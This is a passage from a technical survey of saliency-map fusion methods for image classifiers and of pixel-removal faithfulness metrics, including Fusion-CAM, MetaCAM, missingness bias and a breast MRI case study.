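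Differences in resolution can also give one map more weight in the merged map. Each cell of a 7×7 Grad-CAM map covers about 1,000 pixels of a 224×224 image, so one bright cell raises all of them, whereas a gradient map's high values are sparse and scattered. Mahlau and Nolde found that maps with many high values, such as Grad-CAM, still contributed more than the others after min–max scaling.

Min–max scaling causes a different problem for signed maps because it gives pixels with no relevance a positive value, as with BiCAM's ImageNet maps. *Explainability of CNN Based Classification Models for Acoustic Signal* (2025) scales Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT to the range 0 to 1 before taking their mean or maximum. DeepLIFT measures contributions relative to a reference input, and these can be negative, so its zero point moves unless the software removes the signs first. The z-score also moves the zero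 point, and Hryniewska-Guzik, Sawicki and Biecek (2024) warn in *NormEnsembleXAI* that centring a map can flip the sign of an attribution.

How much normalizing each map matters depends on the fusion rule. In a mean, subtracting a constant from one map lowers every pixel of the combined map equally, so only the divisor affects the pixel ranking. In a product of non-negative maps, dividing one map by a constant doesn't change the ranking, but moving its zero point does. A maximum is sensitive to both the zero point and the divisor.

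The results of Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues mostly fit this. They combined twelve maps of a ResNet-18 on 500 ImageNet images, a fifth of them held out for testing, and compared the z-score with a scaling that divides by the standard deviation without centring. When they took the mean, the two scalings tied on a pixel-removal test (0.023, where lower is better) and on how often the map's peak fell on the object (0.79). When they took the minimum, dropping the centring worsened the pixel-removal score from 0.058 to 0.078 and the peak score from 0.638 to 0.570. When they took the maximum, the scores barely changed, so the choice of scaling isn't always important.

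Mahlau and Nolde compared ways to scale maps before averaging them, using 2,000 ImageNet images. Min–max scaling gave the best insertion score, and dividing each map by its total or its Euclidean norm gave the best deletion score. Z-score scaling came close to the best on both, so it is a reasonable default when averaging maps.

### Product, mean, maximum and weights

The table shows five rules applied to two pixels. The two component maps agree fairly well on the first pixel and disagree strongly on the second.

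| Rule | Values 0.8 and 0.6 | Values 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Maximum | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Weighted mean (weights 0.3 and 0.7) | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Mean minus half the standard deviation | 0.65 | 0.30 |

Multiplying the maps removes any pixel that scores near zero in one of them. This helps when one map spills into the background but hurts when one map covers only part of the evidence. Taking the maximum keeps every pixel that scores high in any map, including mistakes, and is the only rule here that ranks the second pixel higher.

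In Mahlau and Nolde's tests, the plain mean had a better insertion score (0.381) than any of its seven component maps, and its deletion score (0.0296) was close to the best. Subtracting half the standard deviation from the mean raised insertion to 0.390 and left deletion almost unchanged at 0.0298. They had tuned that setting on ImageNet, so its result on a second dataset, of traffic signs, is better evidence. There it improved insertion from 0.674 to 0.680 and deletion from 0.0667 to 0.0657. Penalising disagreement between maps therefore seems to help slightly, at least on a ResNet-18.

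Adding more maps did not always help. When Mahlau and Nolde added maps in order from best to worst, the fourth, fifth and seventh lowered the insertion score, and two maps were enough for the best deletion score. They still recommend using every available map because finding the best subset is tedious, although anyone who wants to report a gain from merging has to score each map anyway.

Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues found that, in every category of metric, at least one component beat all of the combinations. Their mean rule scored 0.023 on the pixel-removal test, where lower is better, against an average of 0.051 for the components. Comparing a combination only with the component average can therefore hide the fact that a single component does better. The best component differed from metric to metric, while the combinations did reasonably well on all of them, so a combination may be useful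 if nobody knows in advance which property will matter.

Another merging rule uses a regression trained to predict the object's outline from the component maps. One version had the highest localization score (0.81) but a worse pixel-removal score (0.102) than the average component. Its maps were brightest in the middle of the image and close to zero at the edges, apparently because the regression had learned that photographers tend to center objects.

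### MetaCAM and the choice of threshold

In *MetaCAM*, Kaczmarek, Miguel and colleagues (2023) tried to keep only the pixels on which several maps agree. They scale each map to the range 0 to 1, add the maps, keep the top $k$% of pixels, and set the rest to zero. They call this a consensus, but because they apply the threshold to the sum, a pixel with values of 1.0 and 0 in two maps ranks above a pixel with a value of 0.45 in both.

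Kaczmarek and colleagues choose MetaCAM's threshold $k$ separately for each image with ROAD, a test that replaces pixels with noisy estimates made from their neighbours. The ROAD score compares the classifier's confidence after removing the least relevant pixels with its confidence after removing the most relevant ones. They keep the threshold with the highest score, then report that score as the result.

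The main example for MetaCAM is one photograph of a cat and a dog, with "cat" as the target class and DenseNet161 as the classifier. MetaCAM scored 0.393, while the eleven individual maps, which had no threshold, ranged from −0.101 to 0.172. Choosing a threshold improved the individual maps too. In that fairer comparison, MetaCAM still scored higher, but by a smaller margin.

The winning combination also has odd components. The best combination first scored 0.295. Adding a map of random noise raised the score to 0.314, and adding Eigen-CAM, which had highlighted the dog instead of the cat, raised it to 0.393. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest that bad maps force the method to keep only the pixels with the strongest consensus. A simpler explanation is that they searched over many combinations and thresholds on the same image and metric, so some additions were likely to help by chance. Noise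 contains no information about the classifier, so the 0.019 gain from adding it is a reason to distrust small leads found this way.

### Fusion-CAM step by step

Fusion-CAM, which Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion-CAM*, published in March 2026, combines Grad-CAM with Score-CAM. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, kept the weighted sum of feature maps from Grad-CAM but replaced the gradients. They enlarge feature map $A^k$ to the size of the image, scale it to the range 0 to 1, multiply the image $x$ by it, and run the classifier again. The channel's weight is based on the resulting class score, compared with the score of a baseline image $x_b$:

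$$C_k = f_c(x \odot \tilde{A}^k) - f_c(x_b), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{e^{C_k}}{\sum_j e^{C_j}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Here $\tilde{A}^k$ is the enlarged and scaled feature map. Score-CAM takes one forward pass per channel. Dekdegue and colleagues measured about 4 seconds per image for Score-CAM on ImageNet and 0.03 seconds for Grad-CAM. The softmax also makes every weight positive, so a channel that lowers the class score still adds to the map.

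Fusion-CAM first sets the lowest 10% of Grad-CAM's pixels to zero to remove background noise. This step does nothing if Grad-CAM's ReLU has already set more than 10% of the pixels to zero.

Next, it weights each map by the class score of the image masked with that map, minus the score of a black image:

$$\beta_G = f_c(L_G \odot x) - f_c(x_{\text{black}}), \qquad \beta_S = f_c(L_S \odot x) - f_c(x_{\text{black}})$$

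where $L_G$ is the thresholded Grad-CAM map and $L_S$ the Score-CAM map. The weighted sum is $L_{GS} = \beta_G L_G + \beta_S L_S$, and it receives a weight $\beta_{GS}$ in the same way.

The last step compares $L_1 = \beta_{GS}L_{GS}$ with $L_2 = \beta_S L_S$ at each pixel. It moves towards the maximum where they are similar and towards the mean where they differ:

$$S = 1 - |L_1 - L_2|, \qquad L = S\,\max(L_1, L_2) + (1-S)\,\frac{L_1+L_2}{2}$$

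For the values 0.8 and 0.6, $S$ is 0.8 and the result is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.78, compared with a mean of 0.70 and a product of 0.48. For 0.9 and 0.1, $S$ is 0.2 and the result is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58, compared with a mean of 0.50 and a product of 0.09.

Both pixels end up exactly 0.08 above their mean, although the maps agree on one and disagree on the other. With $d = |L_1 - L_2|$, the rule simplifies to

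$$L = \frac{L_1+L_2}{2} + \frac{d(1-d)}{2}$$

The result never falls below the mean as long as $d$ is at most 1. The added term is zero when the maps agree completely and largest when they differ by 0.5, although Dekdegue and colleagues describe the rule as reinforcing pixels on which the maps agree. For example, a pixel with values 0.7 and 0.7 stays at 0.70, while one with values 0.95 and 0.45, which has the same mean, rises to 0.825. Mahlau and Nolde's best rule instead subtracts for disagreement.

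The two inputs to this step aren't independent either, because $L_1$ already contains Score-CAM. The published equations don't rescale the sum, so if all three weights are 0.9 and both original maps are at their maximum of 1, then $L_1$ is 1.62, $L_2$ is 0.9, and $S$ is only 0.28. Unless the software rescales $L_1$ first, the formula would score two maps in perfect agreement as conflicting.

### Results on three convolutional backbones

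Dekdegue and colleagues mainly used Average Drop and Average Increase. Both multiply the image by the map and run the classifier again. If $y$ is the original class score and $o$ the score of the masked image, the drop is $\max(0, y-o)/y$, averaged over images, and lower is better. Average Increase is the share of images for which $o$ is higher than $y$. Each cell below gives the drop and then the increase on ImageNet, in percent:

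| Backbone | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM | Fusion-CAM | Gain over Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26.32 / 30.15 | 20.13 / 32.85 | 13.25 / 42.25 | 6.88 / 9.40 |
| VGG16 | 16.88 / 37.20 | 16.00 / 39.85 | 11.49 / 43.10 | 4.51 / 3.25 |
| MobileNet | 47.98 / 14.00 | 30.95 / 24.00 | 29.60 / 26.00 | 1.35 / 2.00 |

The gain is positive on all three backbones but much smaller on MobileNet, and none of the three is a transformer. Dekdegue and colleagues report using 2,000 ImageNet images, but the Average Increase scores of all seven methods on MobileNet are whole percentages, which would be very unlikely with 2,000 images and expected with 100. If the sample was 100 images, the 2-point gain on MobileNet amounts to two images.

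On ResNet-50, Fusion-CAM also had the best Average Drop and Average Increase on PASCAL VOC 2007 and on four sets of plant photographs, with 1,000 images from each plant set. The ablation uses ResNet-50 and ImageNet and adds one step at a time:

| Version | Average Drop | Average Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of Grad-CAM and Score-CAM | 17.96 | 36.75 |
| With threshold | 17.10 | 36.95 |
| With weights | 15.26 | 38.55 |
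| With pixel blending | 13.25 | 42.25 |

The plain sum beats Score-CAM's drop of 20.13 by 2.17 points. The threshold lowers the drop by another 0.86 points, the weights by 1.84 and the blending by 2.01. The ablation doesn't replace the blending rule with a plain mean or maximum of the same two inputs, so it's unclear whether the pixel-by-pixel comparison is responsible for the final improvement. Grad-CAM++ has a lower drop than Grad-CAM on its own (23.60 against 26.32), but using it instead of Grad-CAM in Fusion-CAM raised the drop from 13.25 to 14.77.

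### Weights that resemble the metric

Fusion-CAM's weights are very close to the quantity that Average Drop measures. Suppose the classifier gives an image a score of 0.9 and a black image a score of 0. Masked with Grad-CAM, the image scores 0.3, and masked with Score-CAM, it scores 0.7. The weights $\beta_G$ and $\beta_S$ are then 0.3 and 0.7, and the drops are 67% and 22%. In general, if the black image scores about zero and masking doesn't raise the score,

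$$\beta \approx y\,(1 - \text{drop})$$

Fusion-CAM gives more weight to whichever component has the lower drop in confidence on an image, and the fused map is then ranked by that same measure. Score-CAM weights channels by nearly the same quantity, and Wang and colleagues describe Average Drop as a similar concept. Score-CAM's lead over Grad-CAM on VGG16 (a drop of 31.5% against 47.8% on 2,000 images, with half the pixels masked out) has the same weakness, because the metric resembles the quantity that sets the method's weights.

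The result still has some value despite the circularity, because neither method searches for the final map with the smallest drop, and about 3 of the 6.88 points gained on ResNet-50 appear before Fusion-CAM applies its own weights. Using such scores is also defensible. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, favour methods that search for regions by masking the image and running the classifier, because this directly tests what the classifier relies on. *Metric-Guided Synthesis of Class Activation Mapping* (2025) goes further and constructs the weights to optimize whichever metric the user selects.

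That argument is not enough, because Average Drop is an imperfect measure of faithfulness and is easy to fool. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) tested a fake map that equals 1 everywhere except in one corner. Its drop was almost zero, because masking with it leaves the picture nearly intact. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) found that naive maps can also score highly on a composite metric meant to prevent this. Dekdegue and colleagues count it as a strength that Fusion-CAM tends to cover more of the image than its components, but wider coverage would lower the drop even if the additional pixels were badly chosen.

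Insertion and deletion are a better check here because they depend on the order of the pixels and not on how bright the map is. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, Fusion-CAM's insertion score was 67.12, against 64.90 for Score-CAM. Its deletion score was 19.26, which is worse than Grad-CAM's 18.23. Insertion minus deletion is 47.86 for Fusion-CAM, still 4.09 higher than the 43.77 for Score-CAM, the better component. But Group-CAM, a single method that is not one of the components, reached 47.62 in about an eighth of the time.

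The combined map seems to improve on the individual maps on ResNet-50, though by less than Average Drop suggests. For VGG16 and MobileNet, Dekdegue and colleagues report only Average Drop and Average Increase, so the evidence that the gain transfers depends entirely on the two metrics most closely related to the method's own weights.

### Fusing layers of one network

*SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, November 2026) combines maps from different layers instead of different methods. At each layer, it arranges the gradients in a matrix with one row per location and one column per channel. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into patterns ordered by strength, and the method keeps the strongest one to three. This leaves a separate weight for each location, whereas Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradients into one number. The method then multiplies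 the weights by the features, scales each layer's map to the range 0 to 1, enlarges it, and takes a weighted mean of the maps.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues combine a fine grid with a coarse one, such as 28×28 with 7×7, because a map can't show detail smaller than one cell. In their brain scans, pituitary tumours cover 1.4% of the image on average, which is less than one cell of an 8×8 grid. Across 859 scans of three tumour types, adding a finer layer raised the share in which the map's peak fell inside the tumour from 25.8% to 43.3%. On 1,401 VOC photographs, where objects are much larger, the share rose only from 91.2% to 94.7%. When they applied the same fusion rule to maps with one weight per channel, the share for tumours fell from 20.5% to 18.7%, so whether the rule helps evidently depends on the maps it combines.

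Faithfulness improved much less. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues measured it on 180 images per dataset, using EfficientNet-B1 for the scans and EfficientNet-B0 for VOC, both convolutional. HiResCAM, the strongest rival, multiplies each feature by its own gradient in a single layer:

| Method | Scans, insertion | Scans, deletion | VOC, insertion | VOC, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD-Fusion CAM, deepest layer only | 0.845 | 0.453 | 0.838 | 0.353 |
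| SVD-Fusion CAM, two layers | 0.847 | 0.510 | 0.848 | 0.349 |
| HiResCAM | 0.840 | 0.442 | 0.854 | 0.341 |

Adding the second layer made the deletion score clearly worse on the scans and changed the other three scores by 0.01 or less. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues attribute the worse score to the metric, because deleting scattered pixels from a scan produces an image unlike anything in the training data. But insertion produces equally strange images, so this is not a good reason to trust the insertion result and discount the deletion one. The researchers do avoid the circularity described above by leaving out Average Drop and Average Increase.

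### Insensitivity inherited from a component

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues also checked whether the maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the weights of the final classification layer with random ones, which ruins the classifier's decisions, and compared each map with the original. They used 60 brain scans and five random draws. The table gives the rank correlations, ignoring their sign:

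| Method | Correlation with the original map |
|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 1.000 |
| LayerCAM | 0.920 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.683 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.330 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, two layers | 0.280 |
| HiResCAM | 0.265 |

Changing the last layer can't affect Eigen-CAM, because it projects the feature maps onto their first principal component and never uses the class score. LayerCAM uses gradients, but only the positive ones, to weight the features at each location. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues conclude that both maps mostly reflect the structure of the image. This slightly overstates the result. Randomizing deeper layers as well lowered the correlations to about 0.55, so the maps depend on the features the backbone has learned, though hardly on how the classifier uses them.

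A combination can inherit this problem. Suppose someone adds a Grad-CAM map with standard deviation $s_g$ to an Eigen-CAM map with standard deviation $s_e$, and the two maps are uncorrelated. After randomization, the Eigen-CAM part is the same as before, while the Grad-CAM part has a correlation of $r$ with its original. If its spread has not changed, the ordinary correlation between the old and new sums is

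$$\frac{r\,s_g^2 + s_e^2}{s_g^2 + s_e^2}$$

With $r = 0.33$ and equal spreads, this is 0.67, twice the value for Grad-CAM alone. If Eigen-CAM's spread is three times as large, it is 0.93. The initial scaling therefore also determines how much of the combined map is independent of the decision. Multiplying the maps can cause the same problem, because the combined map stays close to zero wherever Eigen-CAM is close to zero, whatever the classifier decides.

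The best MetaCAM combination included Eigen-CAM, and its ROAD score rose when Eigen-CAM was added, so a good faithfulness score does not guarantee that a map depends on the class. Fusion-CAM may have a milder version of this problem through Score-CAM. Wang and colleagues use logits in their algorithm listing but recommend probabilities in their text. If software puts probabilities into the softmax over channels, the largest weight is at most about 2.7 times the smallest, and the map is close to a plain average of the features, whatever the class. Wang and colleagues report that Score-CAM passes a sanity check, but Dekdegue and colleagues did not run one on Fusion-CAM.

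Running the check on the components first takes little compute, since it only requires randomizing one layer and computing each map again. If one component hardly changes, the tester can replace it with a blurred copy of the image or a centred blob, scaled to the same spread, and score the combination again. If the gain remains, it did not come from information about the classifier in that component.

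## Scoring a map by removing and restoring pixels

Fusion-CAM's weights and its main metrics both come from masking the image and running the classifier again. Most measures of faithfulness work this way. If a map highlights the pixels a classifier relies on, removing them should lower the target score, and restoring them should raise it again. The measures differ in which pixels they alter, what they replace them with, and how they combine the resulting classifier outputs into one number. Each of these choices can change which map scores best.

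### Deletion and insertion

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the two best-known measures. One of them, deletion, removes pixels from most to least relevant, records the probability of the predicted class at each step, and scores the map by the area under the resulting curve, where smaller is better.

Suppose the probability is 0.90 for the full image and falls to 0.50, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 as a map's ranking removes one quarter of the pixels after another. The area is

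$$0.25\left(\frac{0.90}{2} + 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.10 + \frac{0.05}{2}\right) \approx 0.32$$

If removing pixels in random order gives probabilities of 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.05, the area under the curve is 0.54, so the map beats random removal by 0.22. Software that averages the five probabilities instead gives 0.35 for the map and 0.53 for random order, a lead of 0.18. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) found little consistency in how papers calculate such scores and showed that the differences can significantly affect the results.

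Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and restores pixels from most to least relevant, so a large area is good. If the filling is the same, restoring the top 30% of pixels produces the same image as deleting the bottom 70%. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out that insertion is then deletion with the least relevant pixels removed first. The two removal orders in the AG-CAM and BiCAM tests were therefore deletion and insertion under different names.

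Petsiuk and colleagues filled in the missing pixels differently for each measure. For insertion, they started from a heavily blurred image, because an oval region restored to a plain canvas might look like a balloon. For deletion, they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often guess what a small blurred region contained.

According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharp maps that pick out a few decisive regions score better under deletion, while spread-out maps that also cover secondary evidence score better under insertion. The paper recommends deletion because its early steps stay close to the original image, whereas insertion starts far from it.

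A steep early fall can also mislead. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) reports that Integrated Gradients had by far the fastest initial fall of three methods but then levelled off. It links this to adversarial examples, because removing a few scattered pixels can fool a network without removing much evidence. On vision transformers, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, found Integrated Gradients best on three measures that remove the most relevant pixels first and worst on one that removes the least relevant first. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score hides this kind of disagreement, so a tester should report both scores.

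### Average Drop, infidelity and faithfulness correlation

Average Drop multiplies the image by the map and measures how much confidence the classifier loses. *Grad-CAM++* (2017) supported its method with a drop of 36.84% on ImageNet, against 46.56% for Grad-CAM. A map scores well if it leaves the useful parts of the image visible, even if everything else stays visible too. The fake map from *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* had a drop of 0.15% on VGG-16 and 0.38% on ResNet-50, while Score-CAM, the best real method, had 26.13% and 8.61%.

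Published values also vary widely for the same method. Grad-CAM's Average Drop on VGG-16 is 66.42% in that comparison, 47.8% in the Score-CAM paper and 16.88% in the Fusion-CAM paper, so copying a competing method's score from one paper into another's table does not give a reliable comparison.

Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues proposed in 2019, treats the map as a forecast. For a random change $I$ subtracted from the image, the map predicts how far the score will fall, and infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction:

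$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\Big(\sum_i I_i S_i - \big(f(x) - f(x - I)\big)\Big)^2\right]$$

Here $S_i$ is the effect the map assigns to a one-unit change in pixel $i$. If each value is instead a pixel's total contribution, as with Integrated Gradients, the predicted effect of removing some pixels is the sum of their values.

In the earlier example, the score rises by 10 only when a sail and a hull are both visible. If the test removes the sail, the hull or both equally often, a map that credits each part with 5 has squared errors of 25, 25 and 0, for an infidelity of 16.7. Crediting each with 10 gives errors of 0, 0 and 100, for an infidelity of 33.3. The lowest possible infidelity is 11.1, when each part gets 6.67, although the credits then add up to 13.3 for a rise of 10. If the test never removed both parts together, the best map would credit each with 10. A map therefore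 gets a low infidelity when its values are the right size for the removals the tester chose. Grad-CAM's values aren't in units of the score, so a tester has to fit a multiplier for them before computing infidelity.

Faithfulness correlation, from Bhatt, Weller and Moura in 2020, drops the requirement about size. It removes many random subsets $T$ of a fixed number of pixels and correlates the map's total over each subset with the fall in the score:

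$$\mathrm{corr}_T\left(\sum_{i\in T} S_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{\setminus T})\right)$$

A perfect score is 1. If we add an irrelevant patch of sky to the boat and remove one region at a time, crediting the sail, hull and sky with 5, 5 and 0 now scores as well as 10, 10 and 0, because both are proportional to the actual falls. With real images, a random tenth of the pixels usually contains about a tenth of every region, so the totals differ little between subsets and noise can hide the differences. That may be why the measure failed to separate methods in the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues.

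### When the mask changes the prediction

These measures attribute a drop in the classifier's score to the missing evidence. But a photograph full of black squares is unlike anything in most classifiers' training data, so the squares themselves may cause the drop.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured this on 10,000 ImageNet images by removing 16×16-pixel patches. As they blacked out more patches, a ResNet-50 increasingly predicted a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It misclassified one picture of a flatworm whether they removed the most salient patches, the least salient or random ones. Once they had removed a quarter of an image, the ResNet's new predictions were largely unrelated to the original class. Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias.

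The bias can make a deletion test useless. Jain and colleagues removed the top-ranked patches from images using three LIME maps and a random order. The maps came from the network itself, the same architecture trained with another seed, and a different architecture. On the ResNet-50, all four rankings changed predictions at about the same rate. On a small vision transformer, ViT-S, removing patches by the network's own map clearly changed the most predictions, and the random order changed few. LIME also works by masking patches, so the bias may have damaged the ResNet's maps as well as the test. Still, random removal changed the ResNet's predictions so quickly that it left little room for a good map to score better.

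The transformer had an advantage because Jain and colleagues dropped its patch tokens instead of painting the patches black. The remaining tokens keep their position codes, and the input contains no black squares. When they did paint the patches black, ViT-S still showed much less bias than ResNet-50, though more than with dropped tokens, so both the architecture and the removal method affect the bias. ResNet-50 has no tokens to drop, and Swin can't simply drop its tokens because its windows and merging steps need a full grid.

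Transformers are not immune. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 to find brain tumours. Blacking out irrelevant patches skewed its predictions towards "healthy" even when the tumour was still visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the classifier predicts each class on masked and on clean images:

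$$\text{bias} = \sum_c p_c^{\text{masked}}\,\ln\frac{p_c^{\text{masked}}}{p_c^{\text{clean}}}$$

If the classifier calls half of the clean scans healthy but 90% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.37. If the proportion doesn't change, the bias is zero. A tester can compute the bias without a saliency map, so it can be checked for every backbone and filling before running a deletion test.

### Retraining and more natural filling

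In 2018 Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain). For every training and test image, it removes the pixels that the map ranks highest. It then trains a new network of the same architecture on the masked training images and measures its accuracy on the masked test images. Because the new network has seen masked images in training, a fall in accuracy is better evidence that the removed pixels carried information than a fall measured without retraining.

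Retraining takes a lot of computing time because each combination of attribution method and removal fraction needs its own network. Jain and colleagues needed about 20 hours on four GPUs to train one ResNet-50, so testing ten methods at five fractions would take 50 runs and about 1,000 hours. They instead trained one network with a random half of the patches removed and tested every map on it. On this network, the ResNet's own LIME map did better than the other three rankings. Retraining the ViT in the same way made little difference.

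ROAR's deeper problem is that it scores a map using a retrained network instead of the one the map explains. Suppose the original classifier recognises boats by their sails. A correct map would mark the sails, and ROAR would remove them, but the new network could learn to use the hulls and stay accurate. The correct map would then score badly. The shape of the holes can also reveal the class, since a bird-shaped hole suggests the picture showed a bird.

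Rong, Leemann and colleagues introduced ROAD (remove and debias) in 2022, and MetaCAM used it to choose its thresholds. ROAD keeps the original classifier rather than retraining it, and changes how it fills in removed pixels. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the edges of the mask harder to detect. The neighbours may be missing too, so ROAD solves for all the missing pixels at once as a system of linear equations.

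But a fill that looks natural can preserve information about the pixels it replaced. Jain and colleagues found that blurring reduced the bias in ResNets, but people could still roughly recognise the objects in fully blurred images. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) found that filling each segment with its own average colour hid less information from a classifier than using one fixed colour throughout, especially when the segments were small. In either case, the classifier's score can stay high even though the removed pixels mattered. A large hole filled from its edges also becomes a smooth smear that doesn't look natural.

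The choice can reverse a result. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* scored maps of defects on semiconductor wafers by deletion with two fillings, using 198 images per backbone:

| Backbone and map | Zero filling | Blurred filling |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18 with attention modules, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 |
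| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 |

Lower is better, so ViT-Tiny goes from a clear first place to third. The paper justifies zero as the natural choice because it represents the background in these images, while blurring may leave a small defect partly visible. That is reasonable for wafers, but photographs have no such background value. The comparison also doesn't include removing pixels in random order, so we can't tell whether ViT-Tiny's score of 0.693 with blurring is good or bad.

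Sridhar and colleagues propose a remedy that takes less computation, correcting the logits and leaving the image and network unchanged. They train a linear correction so that a masked image receives the class that the classifier gave the clean one. With 1,000 classes, the correction has just over a million parameters and can overfit. Training also pushes the prediction towards the original class even when the removed patches contained the evidence for it, such as a tumour, so the correction may suppress the fall in class score that deletion tests measure.

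### Comparing scores between backbones

A raw deletion score depends on how confident the backbone is. Suppose a second backbone gives probabilities two thirds as high at every step of the worked example. The map's area falls from 0.32 to 0.21, which looks like an improvement although the map ranks the pixels no better. The random order's area also falls, from 0.54 to 0.36, so the map's lead over the random order shrinks from 0.22 to 0.15. The lead is 41% of the random order's area on both backbones.

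The insertion score from restoring pixels in random order varies between networks, so a method's score has to be compared with it. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) reports random-order scores of 0.233, 0.166, 0.115 and 0.138 for four networks on 2,000 ImageNet images. RISE, which averages random masks weighted by the class probability each one leaves, scored between 0.439 and 0.546, but its lead over the random order varied much less, from 0.305 to 0.324. Occlusion, which covers one region at a time, had nearly equal scores on two of the networks, but it did worse than the random order on one (0.154, or 0.079 below) and better on the other (0.152, or 0.037 above).

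The random order scatters holes across the image, while a map usually removes connected regions. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that scattered holes can disrupt a classifier's predictions more than orderly ones, so a map could score worse than the random order only because its mask has fewer edges. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) added Grad-CAM as a reference to try to make the comparison fairer. The map of a different image could also serve as the reference, since it has the typical shape but the wrong content. In either case, the reference should remove patches of the same size as the map does, and the tester should average over several random draws.

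The size of a map's lead over random pixel removal isn't directly comparable between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. If black patches disrupt the ResNet's predictions whatever they cover, its random curve falls quickly and every map has a small lead, so a small lead doesn't mean the maps are worse. It is safer to compare rankings and whether each map beats random removal, and to repeat the test with the removed pixels replaced by a constant colour, a blur and values based on their neighbours. A result that holds with all three is unlikely to come from one choice of filling.

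### The breast MRI study

The case study *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, September 2026) shows how much these choices can matter on a single classifier. It uses a public dataset of 1,022 single-breast scans, each labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion. The classifier passes each slice of a scan through a vision transformer and combines the slices with a second transformer. Its accuracy on the 116 test scans was only 0.57, but a map can still be faithful to a weak classifier.

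They removed patches in steps of 5% with four fillings. Two were fixed values far outside the normal range of intensities ("black" and "white"), and the third was each scan's own minimum intensity. The fourth, attention masking, stops the transformer from attending to the removed patches, which has much the same effect as dropping their tokens. The table gives deletion areas, where lower is better, for the random order and four of the methods:

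| Method | Black | Minimum | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient attention rollout adds gradients to attention rollout, and Grad-SAM weights attention maps by gradients. With black filling, every method is within 0.01 of the random order, and HiResCAM is slightly worse than it, so a tester who used only black patches would have concluded that none of the maps was much use. With attention masking, the best methods beat the random order by 0.176.

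Poolpol and colleagues conclude that rankings depend strongly on the filling, but the evidence is weaker for the top two methods, which never differ by more than 0.010 and whose confidence intervals overlap under every filling. They also write that maps perform similarly to random masking under fixed-intensity replacement, but this is true only of black. With white, Grad-CAM's interval (0.314 to 0.350) is well below the random order's (0.383 to 0.435). The filling mostly changed how well the test separated good maps from bad ones.

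The winner also depended slightly on which part of the curve was scored. With attention masking, gradient attention rollout was ahead over the first 30% of removals (0.110 against 0.117), while Grad-CAM was ahead on insertion (0.637 against 0.621).

The choice of target made a much larger difference. Plain attention maps don't depend on the class, so Poolpol and colleagues also built versions of the gradient methods that average the maps for all three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random order's 0.512. Last-layer attention scored 0.407 and attention rollout 0.413, so both beat the averaged Grad-CAM. The averaged versions also use absolute gradients in place of the ReLU, so the loss of class information may not explain the whole change. But when a class-specific map beats an attention map, part of its lead may come from class information. Multiplying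 attention by a gradient map can give the same advantage.

Poolpol and colleagues list patch size and the choice between the predicted and true class as further pitfalls, but they didn't vary either. Jain and colleagues varied patch size and found that the ResNet's bias persisted at every size, though it was weaker with very large patches.

### Testing groups of pixels separately

Deletion removes the tenth most relevant group of pixels only after the first nine are gone, so it says little about what that group does in an intact image. Wu and colleagues remove each group on its own. They sort the pixels by relevance into $K$ equal groups, usually ten, and replace one group at a time with the image's mean value. For each pair of groups, they check whether the one with the higher total relevance $s$ also causes at least as large a fall in the class probability. The result, which they call the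 salience-guided faithfulness coefficient (SaCo), is

$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \pm\,(s_i - s_j)}{\sum_{i<j} (s_i - s_j)}$$

with a plus sign for pairs in the expected order and a minus sign for the others.

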